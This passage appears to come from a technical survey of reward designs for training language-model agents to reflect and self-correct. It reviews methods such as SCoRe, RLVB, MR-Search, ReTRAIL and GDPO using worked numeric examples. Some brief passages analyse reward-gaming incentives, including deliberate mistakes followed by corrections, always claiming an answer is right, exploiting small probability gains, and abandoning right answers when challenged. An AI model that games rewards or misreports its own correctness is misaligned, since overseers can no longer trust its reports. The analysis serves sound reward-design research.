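R_self = tanh(n / τ),

where n is the number of productive reflections and τ is 2. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1, so that the model gains little from adding more and more reflections.

Jiang and colleagues apply this only to open-ended tasks, but the database question makes for a simple illustration. Suppose that the reference is the correct query, and that its probability changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

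| Step | Probability of the correct query afterwards | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| (before reasoning) | 5% | |
| "The orders table has a date column." | 10% | No, not a reflection |
| "Wait, a customer can order twice." | 40% | Yes |
| "But perhaps I should leave out refunds." | 30% | No, the probability fell |
| "Let me think. I need distinct customers." | 60% | Yes |

With n = 2, the reward is tanh(1) = 0.76. One productive reflection would have earned 0.46, and a third, fourth and fifth would bring the total to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99.

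A second reward compares the whole rollout, reasoning and response, with the other rollouts for the same prompt. It is the fraction of those others after which the model gives the reference a lower probability than it does after this one. The total reward is 0.3 times this fraction plus 0.7 times R_self. If the rollout in the example beats 9 of the other 15, its total reward is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.71. On maths problems, where a program can check the answer, the model gets only an outcome reward.

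Counting steps is a crude way to measure progress. "Wait, a customer can order twice" made the correct query four times as probable, but it would have counted the same if it had raised the probability from 10% to 10.1%. Jiang and colleagues deliberately ignore the size of each gain to keep the agent from exploiting small fluctuations in probability. But a reflection with no real effect may still raise the probability slightly by chance and get full credit. The doubt about refunds, which made the correct query less probable, receives no penalty.

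The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples of reasoning with explicit reflection, then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. Other language models graded the results on four writing benchmarks.

| Qwen3-8B | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Then both rewards | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
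| Then rank reward only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Then reflection reward only | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Then a judge with a rubric | 32.5 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 76.4 |

The biggest difference between using both rewards and using the rank alone is 8.2 points, on HelloBench's generation tasks, but the standard deviations there are about 10. The difference of 1.0 on WritingBench is more credible because the standard deviations are only about 0.6. With the reflection reward alone, the model scored below its starting point on two of the four benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues suspect it learned to overthink without writing a better response.

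The combined reward beat the rubric judge on all four. To show that the rank reward tracks quality, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the rankings of strong language models and found a moderate correlation, between 0.5 and 0.6. This evidence is slightly awkward because the method is meant to avoid relying on such models as judges. It also supports only the rank, not the count of reflections.

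A reference also limits what counts as progress. Any prompt allows many good stories, and a reflection that leads the model to a better idea than the reference's may well lower the reference's probability. This would be less of a problem for a database query with one correct result.

### Stated belief against the evidence

All the scores based on a known answer can reward lucky guesses. Suppose an agent is looking for an object under one of four cups. It has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the object is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. If the agent declares that the object must be under cup 4, it overstates what it knows, even if the object is there. A score based on the object's actual location would reward this declaration half the time.

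In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) score agents against the evidence. They train vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in simulated games. The simulator contains the rules that link the hidden answer to what the agent sees, so it can compute the posterior, the probability of each possible answer given the observations so far. Before every action, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4", which the simulator can check against the posterior.

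The score for the line has several parts. One is the logarithmic score from before, which penalises the agent heavily for ruling out a cup that is still possible. Used alone, it would teach the agent to hedge by listing too many cups, so another part charges for cups that the evidence has already excluded. Both carry a small weight. The main part depends on what a well-informed player would do if the agent's line were true, and on whether that would be a good move given the actual evidence. A second score, for the action, is the log-probability that this well-informed player (the "teacher") would choose the action the agent took. Here are the scores for four possible turns after the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, where 0 is the best possible:

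| Stated belief | Action | Belief score | Action score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2, 4 | Lift cup 2 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| All cups | Lift cup 2 | −2.64 | 0.00 |
| Cups 2, 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −0.07 | −7.42 |
| Cup 4 | Answer "cup 4" | −9.92 | −7.42 |

These scores don't depend on where the object is, so a lucky guess earns no extra reward. The trainer also samples several turns from the same point in a game and compares them only with one another, which avoids giving every turn in a rollout the same score.

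The main method, RLVB, nevertheless uses only the action score. Sin and colleagues tried the belief score as a variant, and for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model it did not help. All the trained versions in this table used the same, smaller set of samples:

| Accuracy (%) | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a belief | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action score | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
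| Action and belief scores | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Belief score only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

The models trained only on HiddenGames, so the other two columns show how well the training transferred to new tasks. Adding the belief score to the action score barely changed accuracy on HiddenGames and lowered it on the other two tasks. Using the belief score alone did not improve accuracy on HiddenGames and lowered it on the other two. This is less surprising given that the belief-only version did not reward the agent for choosing good actions or answering correctly.

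The belief score seems to have improved the beliefs of two of the three models. On HiddenGames, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with both scores listed exactly the right possibilities on 69.9% of turns, compared with 45.5% for the version trained on actions alone. These more accurate beliefs did not lead to more correct answers, as the model trained with both scores answered correctly in 27.9% of games, compared with 31.1% for the other version. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because in the 4B runs behind the corresponding figures, the version without the belief score had more training samples.

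With the action score alone and the full set of samples, RLVB raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. GRPO with an outcome reward lowered it by 1.0 point on average.

The same study contains some evidence for rewarding beliefs. In one comparison method, a language model that could see the hidden answer judged the agent's stated beliefs at every turn, and the agent also received an outcome reward. This agent was on average 13.0 points more accurate than one trained with the same algorithm on outcomes alone. Part of the gap comes from the format, since stating a belief raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points even without training. Training had also made the outcome-only agent worse than the untrained model. Still, rewarding beliefs may help more when the agent would otherwise learn only from the final result than when a teacher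 already scores every action.

The exact posterior makes a judge unnecessary. For one of the models, RLVB took 74.2 GPU-hours, compared with 120.1 for the judged method, which also made about 12,600 calls to the judge. But few tasks allow the posterior to be calculated exactly. Sin and colleagues use games in which the simulator can list every possible hidden answer and each observation rules some of them out. By contrast, after the database agent learns that there were 412 orders in March, the number of customers could be anything from 1 to 412. The probability of each number depends on how often people place repeat orders, and the training software has no exact rule for that.

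### Cost, reference answers and blind spots

The scores differ a good deal in what they require during training.

| What is scored | What training needs | Main extra cost | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The correct final answer | Almost none | Whether the reasons given are sound |
| The text, by a judge | A capable judge, but no reference answer for the score itself | A model call for every rollout | Errors that the judge cannot detect |
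| Labelled steps, by rules | An environment with a log that a program can check | Writing the rules | Anything the rules do not anticipate |
| Gain in the probability of a reference | A full reference response | Scoring the reference after every reasoning step | The size of the gain, and good answers unlike the reference |
| Stated belief | A simulator that can compute the posterior | Building the simulator | Whether the agent acts on the belief |

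Confidence is the obvious choice when a program can check the final answer, as with database queries, because it requires nothing beyond what the outcome reward already uses. A judge is most useful when there is no reference answer, although RLERR's results come from maths, where there usually is one.

The last blind spot in the table applies to more than beliefs. Suppose the database agent sees 412 and writes that the query counted orders, that it should have counted distinct customers, and that its confidence in the result is 0.05. It then submits the query unchanged, so the user gets the wrong number. Under RLCR, the agent earns −0.0025, almost the highest reward a wrong answer can earn. Under OPERA's rule, the remark would count as productive if it began with "wait", because it makes the correct query more probable. The judge would rate the remark as true, specific and constructive, and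 might take off points only because the agent never applied the correction.

In Sin and colleagues' experiments, untrained models gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where their evidence was insufficient and their own belief line still listed several possibilities, depending on the model and the benchmark. After training on the action score, the figure was between 0.1% and 2.2%.

*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most existing process rewards credit steps that resemble reflection or verification without estimating whether those steps contributed to the agent's final success.

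## How can a reflection be scored by what the agent does next?

Some training methods reward a reflection if the agent does better after it, regardless of the reflection's content.

### Rewarding an explanation when the retry succeeds

Bensal and colleagues reward the explanation that a model writes after a failure if the model then succeeds on a retry. They train only on the explanation, so they don't reward the retry. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar loop but also rewards the retry.

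Suppose the query that counted orders has failed, and the trainer samples four explanations with one retry after each:

| Explanation | Retry | Advantage of the explanation | Advantage of the new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count distinct customers, not rows." | Right | +1 | 0 |
| "A customer may appear twice." | Right | +1 | 0 |
| "The date filter may be off." | Wrong | −1 | 0 |
| "I should be more careful." | Wrong | −1 | 0 |

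Bensal and colleagues write that they do nothing when a retry fails. But under GRPO, a reward of zero is below average in a group with some successes, so training also makes explanations like the last two less likely.

They tested the method on Countdown and on function calling, where the model must pick the right software tool for a request and fill in its parameters exactly. The second-try columns count a question as correct if either try succeeded.

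| Accuracy (%) | First try, before training | First try, after | Second try, before training | Second try, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6 | 48.6 | 34.8 | 52.9 |
| Function calling, Qwen2 7B | 66.4 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 |
| Function calling, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 34.9 | 10.2 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 50.3 |

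Retries became more effective. The 1.5B Countdown model's second try fixed about 4% of its failures before training and 16% afterwards. The change was much smaller for the Llama model on function calling, from 17% to 20%.

Most of the improvement came on the first try, though. The 1.5B Countdown model's final accuracy rose by 34.8 points, and its accuracy before writing any explanation rose by 28.9. This is puzzling, since training never rewarded an answer. Bensal and colleagues hypothesize that learning to reflect improves a model's reasoning in general.

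The researchers' own results on other benchmarks give little support to the idea that training improved reasoning in general. On four general tests, most scores moved by less than a point, and the 7B Countdown model lost about two points on each of the two maths tests. The researchers ran these tests to check that training had done no damage, but better general reasoning should have raised at least the maths scores.

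A narrower explanation is that the same weights produce both reflections and answers. If a reflection works out the right equation and the retry copies it, rewarding the reflection comes close to rewarding the answer. Training may also have taught the models a few habits specific to each task. The smallest function-calling model chose the wrong tool on 33.9% of first tries before training and 21.3% afterwards. Its formatting errors fell from 8.2% to 4.8%, but its parameter errors stayed at 25.3%.

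Using two models removes some of this ambiguity. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) train a "reflector" that reads another model's attempts and rewrites its instructions. The other model, the actor, then replays the same three or five tasks under the new instructions, and its average score is the reflector's reward. The actor's parameters never change, so a higher score cannot come from a better actor. The new instructions could still reveal the solutions to those particular tasks, so Shalev and colleagues also tested the reflectors on types of task absent from training. On most of them, the trained reflectors did better than an untrained one.

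### Rewarding a change from wrong to right

An older method, SCoRe, deals with the harder case where nobody tells the model whether its first answer was wrong. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model solve a problem, told it there might be an error, and asked it to rewrite the solution. The model has no separate reflection step, so any checking happens inside the second solution.

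Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of maths problems right on its first attempt but 41.4% on its second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

Rewarding the second attempt for being correct did not teach the model to correct itself. Both attempts improved together, and the model soon stopped changing its answers, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. They point out that a model can do equally well on the training problems by fixing its mistakes or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it, but only learning to fix mistakes would help when it gets a new problem wrong.

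SCoRe tries to prevent the collapse in two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's, so that the model still has mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

b = α · (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight α is 10. There are four possible cases:

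| First attempt → second attempt | Reward for the first attempt | Bonus | Total reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |

Each attempt gets only its own reward. If the first attempt also got credit for the second, a deliberate mistake followed by a correction would earn 0 + 11 = 11, while two right answers would earn 1 + 1 = 2.

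A right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one whether the first answer was wrong (11 versus 0) or right (1 versus −10), even though the table seems to favour corrections heavily. Once the second attempt starts, r₁ is fixed, so subtracting it adds nothing to the expected update, as with the last verdict in Zhu's experiments. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's outcome reward by 11. This makes the second attempt count for much more than the first, and for more than the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

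After training, the model got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Nearly all of the improvement in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model did this on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Without the bonus, second-attempt accuracy was 62.6%, or nine fewer problems out of 500.

A model trained to leave its right answers alone may still abandon them when challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, applied SCoRe to two newer open models and then confronted them with other models' answers. The models' first answers improved, but the models gave up right answers under challenge about as often as they had before SCoRe training. Without SCoRe training, Qwen3-8B gave up right answers between 17% and 61% of the time, depending on the challenger.

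Abbasloo and Cheng's method has the model answer, argue against its answer, judge whether that argument holds, and answer again. Training rewards right answers and accurate judgements, and penalises the model equally for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction. The opposing argument earns no reward, so training does not encourage the model to make it easy to dismiss. Models trained this way abandoned right answers less often than models trained in more usual ways, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2 9B.

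### Giving credit for later attempts

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a chain of attempts. Its method, *MR-Search*, trains an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each answer, the agent reflects and searches again, with its earlier attempts still in its context. It gets no feedback during the task on whether its answers are right.

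Each search that ends in an answer is called an episode. The trainer samples several chains of episodes for the same question and compares each episode's reward with the average reward at the same position in the other chains. An episode's advantage is the sum of these differences from that episode to the end of the chain. Here are four invented chains:

| Chain | Answers | Differences from the other chains | Advantages of the three episodes |
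|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, right, right | −0.33, +0.67, +0.33 | +0.67, +1.00, +0.33 |
| B | Wrong, wrong, wrong | −0.33, −0.67, −1.00 | −2.00, −1.67, −1.00 |
| C | Right, right, right | +1.00, +0.67, +0.33 | +2.00, +1.00, +0.33 |
| D | Wrong, wrong, right | −0.33, −0.67, +0.33 | −0.67, −0.33, +0.33 |

Chain A's first episode gets +0.67 despite its wrong answer, because the later episodes in the chain went well. Chain B's first episode has the same wrong answer but gets −2.00.

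On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.0%. When Xiao and colleagues removed the credit for later episodes, the average fell to 43.8%, barely above the 43.5% in the same comparison for Search-R1, an agent trained only on its final answers. (Search-R1 scored 42.1% in the main results.) Credit for later episodes evidently helps, but it is unclear how much the reflections contribute, because every token the agent writes in an episode, including its searches and its answer, gets the same advantage.

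### Comparing a new branch with the one it replaced

Another method gives the reflection a score of its own. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, train agents in games and simulated tasks where the software can restore an earlier state. When things are going badly, the agent can ask to go back. It writes a short reflection on the branch it is abandoning and continues from the earlier state with that reflection in view. Their method, ReTRAIL, gives the reflection the reward

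r_ref = V(new branch) − V(abandoned branch),

where V is a measure of progress that the software can compute. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, it is the largest fraction of the task's conditions that the agent met at any point along the branch. Suppose a task has four conditions, one of which the agent has already met at the point to which it returns. If the abandoned branch got no further and the new one reaches three, the reflection earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It earns this even if the agent never finishes the task.

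The trainer then normalises this reward against the rewards of other reflections on the same task, separately from the advantages of the agent's actions. If four reflections receive 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.18, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two reflections that received 0.25 preceded real progress but are not reinforced, because that progress was only average. These advantages apply only to the reflection tokens, and the reflection term in the training objective has a weight of 0.5.

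When Ye and colleagues rewarded the new branch's progress without subtracting the abandoned branch's, success with up to three attempts fell from 95.3% to 80.2% in Minesweeper and from 93.7% to 84.9% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. This is probably because some starting points are much easier than others. Without the subtraction, a poor reflection at an easy point can get a higher reward than a good one at a hard point.

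The Minesweeper result is the most impressive of the four benchmark results, since the best competing method reached only 70.8%. But Minesweeper suits this approach unusually well. Each board has 36 cells and three mines, so an agent that hits a mine knows where a third of the mines are when it retries the same board. Going from one attempt to three raised ReTRAIL's success rate by 31.8 points in Minesweeper, but by only 9.2 points in ScienceWorld's simulated science tasks and 4.5 in ALFWorld.

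### Retries that would have succeeded anyway

All of these rewards treat an improvement after a reflection as evidence that the reflection helped, but a language model can fail once and succeed the next time by chance. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, took 181 failed attempts to repair bugs in real Python projects and had the agent start again with no information about the failure. It succeeded 29.8% of the time. A useless reflection before each retry could therefore have earned a reward in about 30% of cases.

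This luck does not necessarily bias training on average, because GRPO compares reflections with one another, and if they are all equally useless, chance does not consistently favour any of them. But luck does make the signal noisy. Suppose a retry succeeds 30% of the time after a useless reflection and 40% of the time after a helpful one, and the trainer runs one retry after each. In 28% of such pairs (0.4 × 0.7), only the retry after the helpful reflection succeeds. In 18% (0.3 × 0.6), only the retry after the useless one does. So when the two results differ, the useless reflection gets the credit 39% of the time (18/46).

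Shalev and colleagues' reward is less noisy because it averages over more attempts. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more exposed to noise. Its agent diagnoses where an attempt went wrong and restarts from that step. If the retry scores higher than the original attempt, the diagnosis becomes an example for the model to imitate. A single lucky retry can therefore train the model to imitate a wrong diagnosis.

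Luck also complicates the branch comparison. An agent usually abandons a branch because it has gone badly, so the next one tends to look better regardless of what the reflection contains. Normalising the rewards removes the average effect but leaves the variation from one retry to the next.

Showing that reflection improves the final results requires a further comparison, in which the same trained model retries the same failures without reflecting. None of the four main methods includes exactly this control, although three of them have something related:

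| Method | Closest comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | None | Whether plain retries would do as well |
| SCoRe | Independent solutions by the same model | Whether a fresh second attempt would match a correction on the same problem |
| MR-Search | Independent attempts by Search-R1, with a majority vote | Whether the MR-Search model itself needs the reflections |
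| ReTRAIL | The raw record of the abandoned branch instead of a reflection | How the agent would do with neither |

SCoRe's comparison is the most informative. With a limit of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, while using half for first solutions and half for correcting them raised it by 10.5%. The trained model's corrections therefore helped more than the same number of new solutions. In ReTRAIL, replacing the reflections with raw records lowered success in Minesweeper from 95.3% to 69.7%. This suggests that a summary is more useful than a full record, but the agent had information about its failure in both conditions.

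The missing control matters most for Reflect, Retry, Reward, because small models can do worse when they see their own failed attempts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three code models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started afresh and 68.8% when it reflected on its failed program and the test results. The 7-billion-parameter model did about the same in both conditions (82.0% and 82.8%). Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

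Bensal and colleagues' models are similar in size to Verma's and also retry with the failed attempt in context. But Verma did not train the models to reflect, so training might overcome the anchoring. Testing a plain retry before and after training would have shown whether it did.

Results with stronger models are also inconclusive. In the Python repair experiment, retries with a written lesson fixed 67 of the failures, compared with 54 for plain retries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection did better in *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark for designing optimisation algorithms, where a retry with reflection solved 94 of 119 failures and a fresh attempt solved 67. But those reflections drew on a judge's reasons for rejecting the first attempt, and the agent also saw its earlier program, so the gain cannot be attributed to reflection alone. The benefit also depended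 on the model. GPT-6 Luna solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it. *VRL-Bench* (2026) likewise found that none of three methods for learning from failure through text beat plain retries in all six settings.

Besides lacking a reflection, a plain retry has a shorter prompt that doesn't mention a failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) therefore includes a control in which the agent gets feedback from a different failure. A similar control for reflections would show whether what a reflection says about the agent's own mistake helps, or whether any text of that kind would work equally well. A trainer could also replay the same attempt with and without its reflection.

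If an agent decides when to reflect, its evaluation also needs to check whether it reflects at all. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested a version of Reflexion in which the model retries only if it labels its own answer wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter model labeled every answer right, so it never reflected. This version of Reflexion still looked like one of the better methods because it used so few tokens.

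## How are the reflection reward and the outcome reward combined?

Once a trainer has scored both the reflection and the final result, it still has to turn the two scores into advantages. The order of the steps matters because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Let r be the outcome reward, c the reflection reward, α the weight and A(·) GRPO's normalisation by the group's mean and standard deviation. Researchers use four main forms:

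| Form | Advantage | Text that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A(r + α·c) | Every token in the rollout |
| Separate advantages | A(r) and α·A(c) | A(r) goes to the actions, α·A(c) to the reflections |
| Rewards per turn | A(turn reward) + λ·A(r) | The tokens of that turn |
| Product | A(r·c) | Every token in the rollout |

### One sum for the whole rollout

Zhu adds the bonus to the outcome reward before normalising. With α = 0.1, the four rollouts of the March question come out as follows:

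| Rollout | Final query counts | Verdict | r | c | r + 0.1·c | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | customers | "right" | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| 2 | customers | "wrong" | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| 3 | orders | "wrong" | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| 4 | orders | "right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |

Rollout 3, the honest failure, still has a negative advantage, but it is closer to zero than the −1 it got without the bonus. Zhu writes that the bonus gives honest reflection "positive relative advantage regardless of task outcome". Here, the advantage is positive only relative to that of the mistaken failure. The gap of 0.20 between the two failures trains the verdict, since the part of the advantage that both verdicts share cancels on average.

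Zhu does not work through a group in which every rollout fails, but under the formula, the size of α has almost no effect on the advantages in such a group. Suppose that one of four failed rollouts gives an honest verdict and the other three give mistaken ones. With α = 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043, so the advantages are +1.73 for the honest rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. With α = 0.01, the mean and standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, and the advantages stay the same. The same holds for any positive α much larger than the tiny constant ε in the denominator. The gap between an honest and a mistaken verdict is 2.31, nearly twelve times the gap in the mixed group.

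The nominal weight therefore holds only approximately, and only in groups with mixed outcomes. With eight rollouts per question, the gap is about 0.2 when four succeed and about 0.3 when one succeeds. When none succeed and one is honest, the gap is about 3. Doubling α doesn't change the gap in such a group, but setting α to zero removes the signal.

The same thing happens when every rollout succeeds. If one of eight successful rollouts ends in needless doubt, its advantage is −2.65. All-success groups are common on easy questions. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets all eight rollouts right about two times in three. Zhu's agents answered roughly three quarters of the questions correctly, so they probably produced more all-success groups than all-failure groups, and the largest penalties would have fallen on doubt. This may partly explain why RefGRPO nearly eliminated needless doubt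 while the agent admitted fewer of its real failures.

The summed reward applies to the query as well as the verdict, so in the all-failure group, the wrong query in the honest rollout also gets +1.73. If all four rollouts contain the same query, the positive and negative updates to it cancel. But an agent can recognise a failure more easily from an error message than from a plausible number, so honest verdicts will tend to follow the more obviously broken queries, and training could make such queries more common. However, Zhu's accuracy figures show no sign of serious harm.

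*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread also makes updates noisier for prompts whose rewards vary little. The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In the all-failure group, an accurate verdict then gets +0.075 and a mistaken one −0.025, and this difference of exactly 0.1 is the same in every group.

### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, proposes a different remedy, aimed at another effect of summing the rewards first. With two rollouts and two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1 each, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though the better rollout satisfied one reward in the first case and both in the second. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish two mixes of rewards that have the same weighted total. With α = 1, for example, a right answer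 with a mistaken verdict earns the same total reward as a wrong answer with an accurate verdict.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and only then adds them:

A = w₁ · A(r) + w₂ · A(c).

A final step normalises these sums across the whole batch of questions. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1, the two example groups look like this before the final step:

| Group | Rollout | A(r) | A(c) | Sum |
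|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1. Right answer, accurate verdict | +1 | +1 | +1.10 |
| Mixed | 2. Right answer, mistaken verdict | +1 | −1 | +0.90 |
| Mixed | 3. Wrong answer, accurate verdict | −1 | +1 | −0.90 |
| Mixed | 4. Wrong answer, mistaken verdict | −1 | −1 | −1.10 |
| All fail | Accurate verdict | 0 | +1.73 | +0.17 |
| All fail | Mistaken verdict (three rollouts) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.06 |

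The mixed group hardly changes, but the honest rollout in the all-failure group drops from +1.73 to +0.17. An accurate verdict is now worth 0.20 more than a mistaken one in the first group and 0.23 more in the second. The batch step keeps the ratio between these gaps the same because it divides every rollout's value by the same number. If these two groups were the whole batch, that number would be 0.71 and the gaps would become 0.28 and 0.32.

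The weight has to multiply the normalised rewards, as it does here and in the restatement of GDPO in *CorrGRPO* (2026). If the trainer multiplied c by 0.1 before normalising it, the weight would cancel in every group, including the mixed ones.

GDPO does not preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts in which the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three rollouts an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that its advantages would be non-zero. GDPO also still divides c by its own spread, so in a group of eight, a single mistaken verdict counts for more than each mistaken verdict would if there were four.

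None of the GDPO experiments rewarded reflection, but they do test what happens when a second reward accompanies correctness. In the first experiment, small Qwen models learned to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and a format reward was 1 or 0. These are averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
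|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO on the sum, without dividing by the spread | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, going from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in format.

Skipping the division by the group's standard deviation probably led to the zero because the format reward contributes at most 1 point to a total that spans 7. In ordinary GRPO, that division enlarges the format reward's effect whenever the rollouts in a group are about equally correct. The same enlargement overrides Zhu's weight in all-failure groups, but it may be what allows a small second reward to have any effect. A trainer who skips the division would probably need a larger α.

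In the second experiment, three models solved maths problems and received one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, which doesn't quite support the researchers' statement that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO. The biggest difference in accuracy was on AIME, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the drop in accuracy seen with GRPO.

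A third experiment, on programming, used two rewards and then three. With two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four benchmarks. With three rewards, it passed about as many tests as GRPO but had fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports worse results with GDPO. Four variants failed to beat a baseline with a single combined reward, and the book attributes this to normalising every reward, which diluted the signal for correctness. One variant used five rewards, another was unstable and a third ran out of memory, so the runs are weak evidence about a careful combination of two. The book recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

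Liu and colleagues also tested that rule, giving the length reward only to correct answers. This raised the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the model's share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

The rule would be a mistake for verdicts. It changes the total to r + α·r·c, which gives the March rollouts 1.1, 1.0, 0 and 0. Writing "right" then earns the bonus when the answer is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, so the best policy is to write "right" every time, and the verdict no longer carries any information. Gating suits a quality such as brevity, which is of little use in a wrong answer, but an admission of failure is accurate only when the answer is wrong, so gating never rewards it.

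### Separate advantages for reflections and actions

GDPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A trainer can instead apply A(r) to the query tokens and α·A(c) to the reflection tokens, so that a wrong query gets no credit for the accurate reflection that follows it. In rollout 3, the query then gets −1 and the accurate reflection gets +0.1, which is positive for the first time. In the all-failure group, the queries get zero and the accurate reflection gets +0.17. ReTRAIL, the branching method described earlier, works on this principle.

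In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a model that answers a maths problem, checks its answer and revises it only if the check finds an error. An answer earns 1 if it is right, and a check earns 1 if it correctly judges whether the answer is right. They use PPO instead of GRPO. PPO is an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the baseline. They normalise the advantages of answers and checks separately, and pass no credit from a later turn to an earlier one, which they found crucial for stable training.

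On 500 maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PAG got 62.2% right on its first answer and 65.2% after checking. The paper's own version of SCoRe went from 61.9% to 63.9%, and a model trained to answer twice went from 62.1% to 64.0%. PAG's gain was larger by a modest margin of about one point. That margin can't all be credited to the separate advantages, because PAG wrote a second answer only after finding fault with the first, while the other two models always wrote one.

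The drawback of cutting the link between turns is that a check that leads to a better answer earns no more reward than an equally accurate one that doesn't. An explanation such as "count distinct customers" would get no reward for its effect on the next query, which is what the retry methods in the previous section try to reward.

### Rewards for each turn

Adding the outcome back in restores that link. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, studied an agent that searches Wikipedia once and then answers a trivia question. Their method, MT-GRPO, computes

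A₁ = A(t) + λ · A(r) for the search turn, and A₂ = A(r) for the answer turn,

where t is the reward for the search. The search earns up to 0.2 for a tool call that works and up to 0.5 for results that contain the answer. These are rewards for actions, but a reward for an accurate reflection could take the same place.

Suppose the database agent correctly rejects its first query and then writes another wrong one. If t normalises to +1 and r to −1, the first turn gets 0 with λ = 1 and +0.5 with λ = 0.5. The second turn gets −1 either way.

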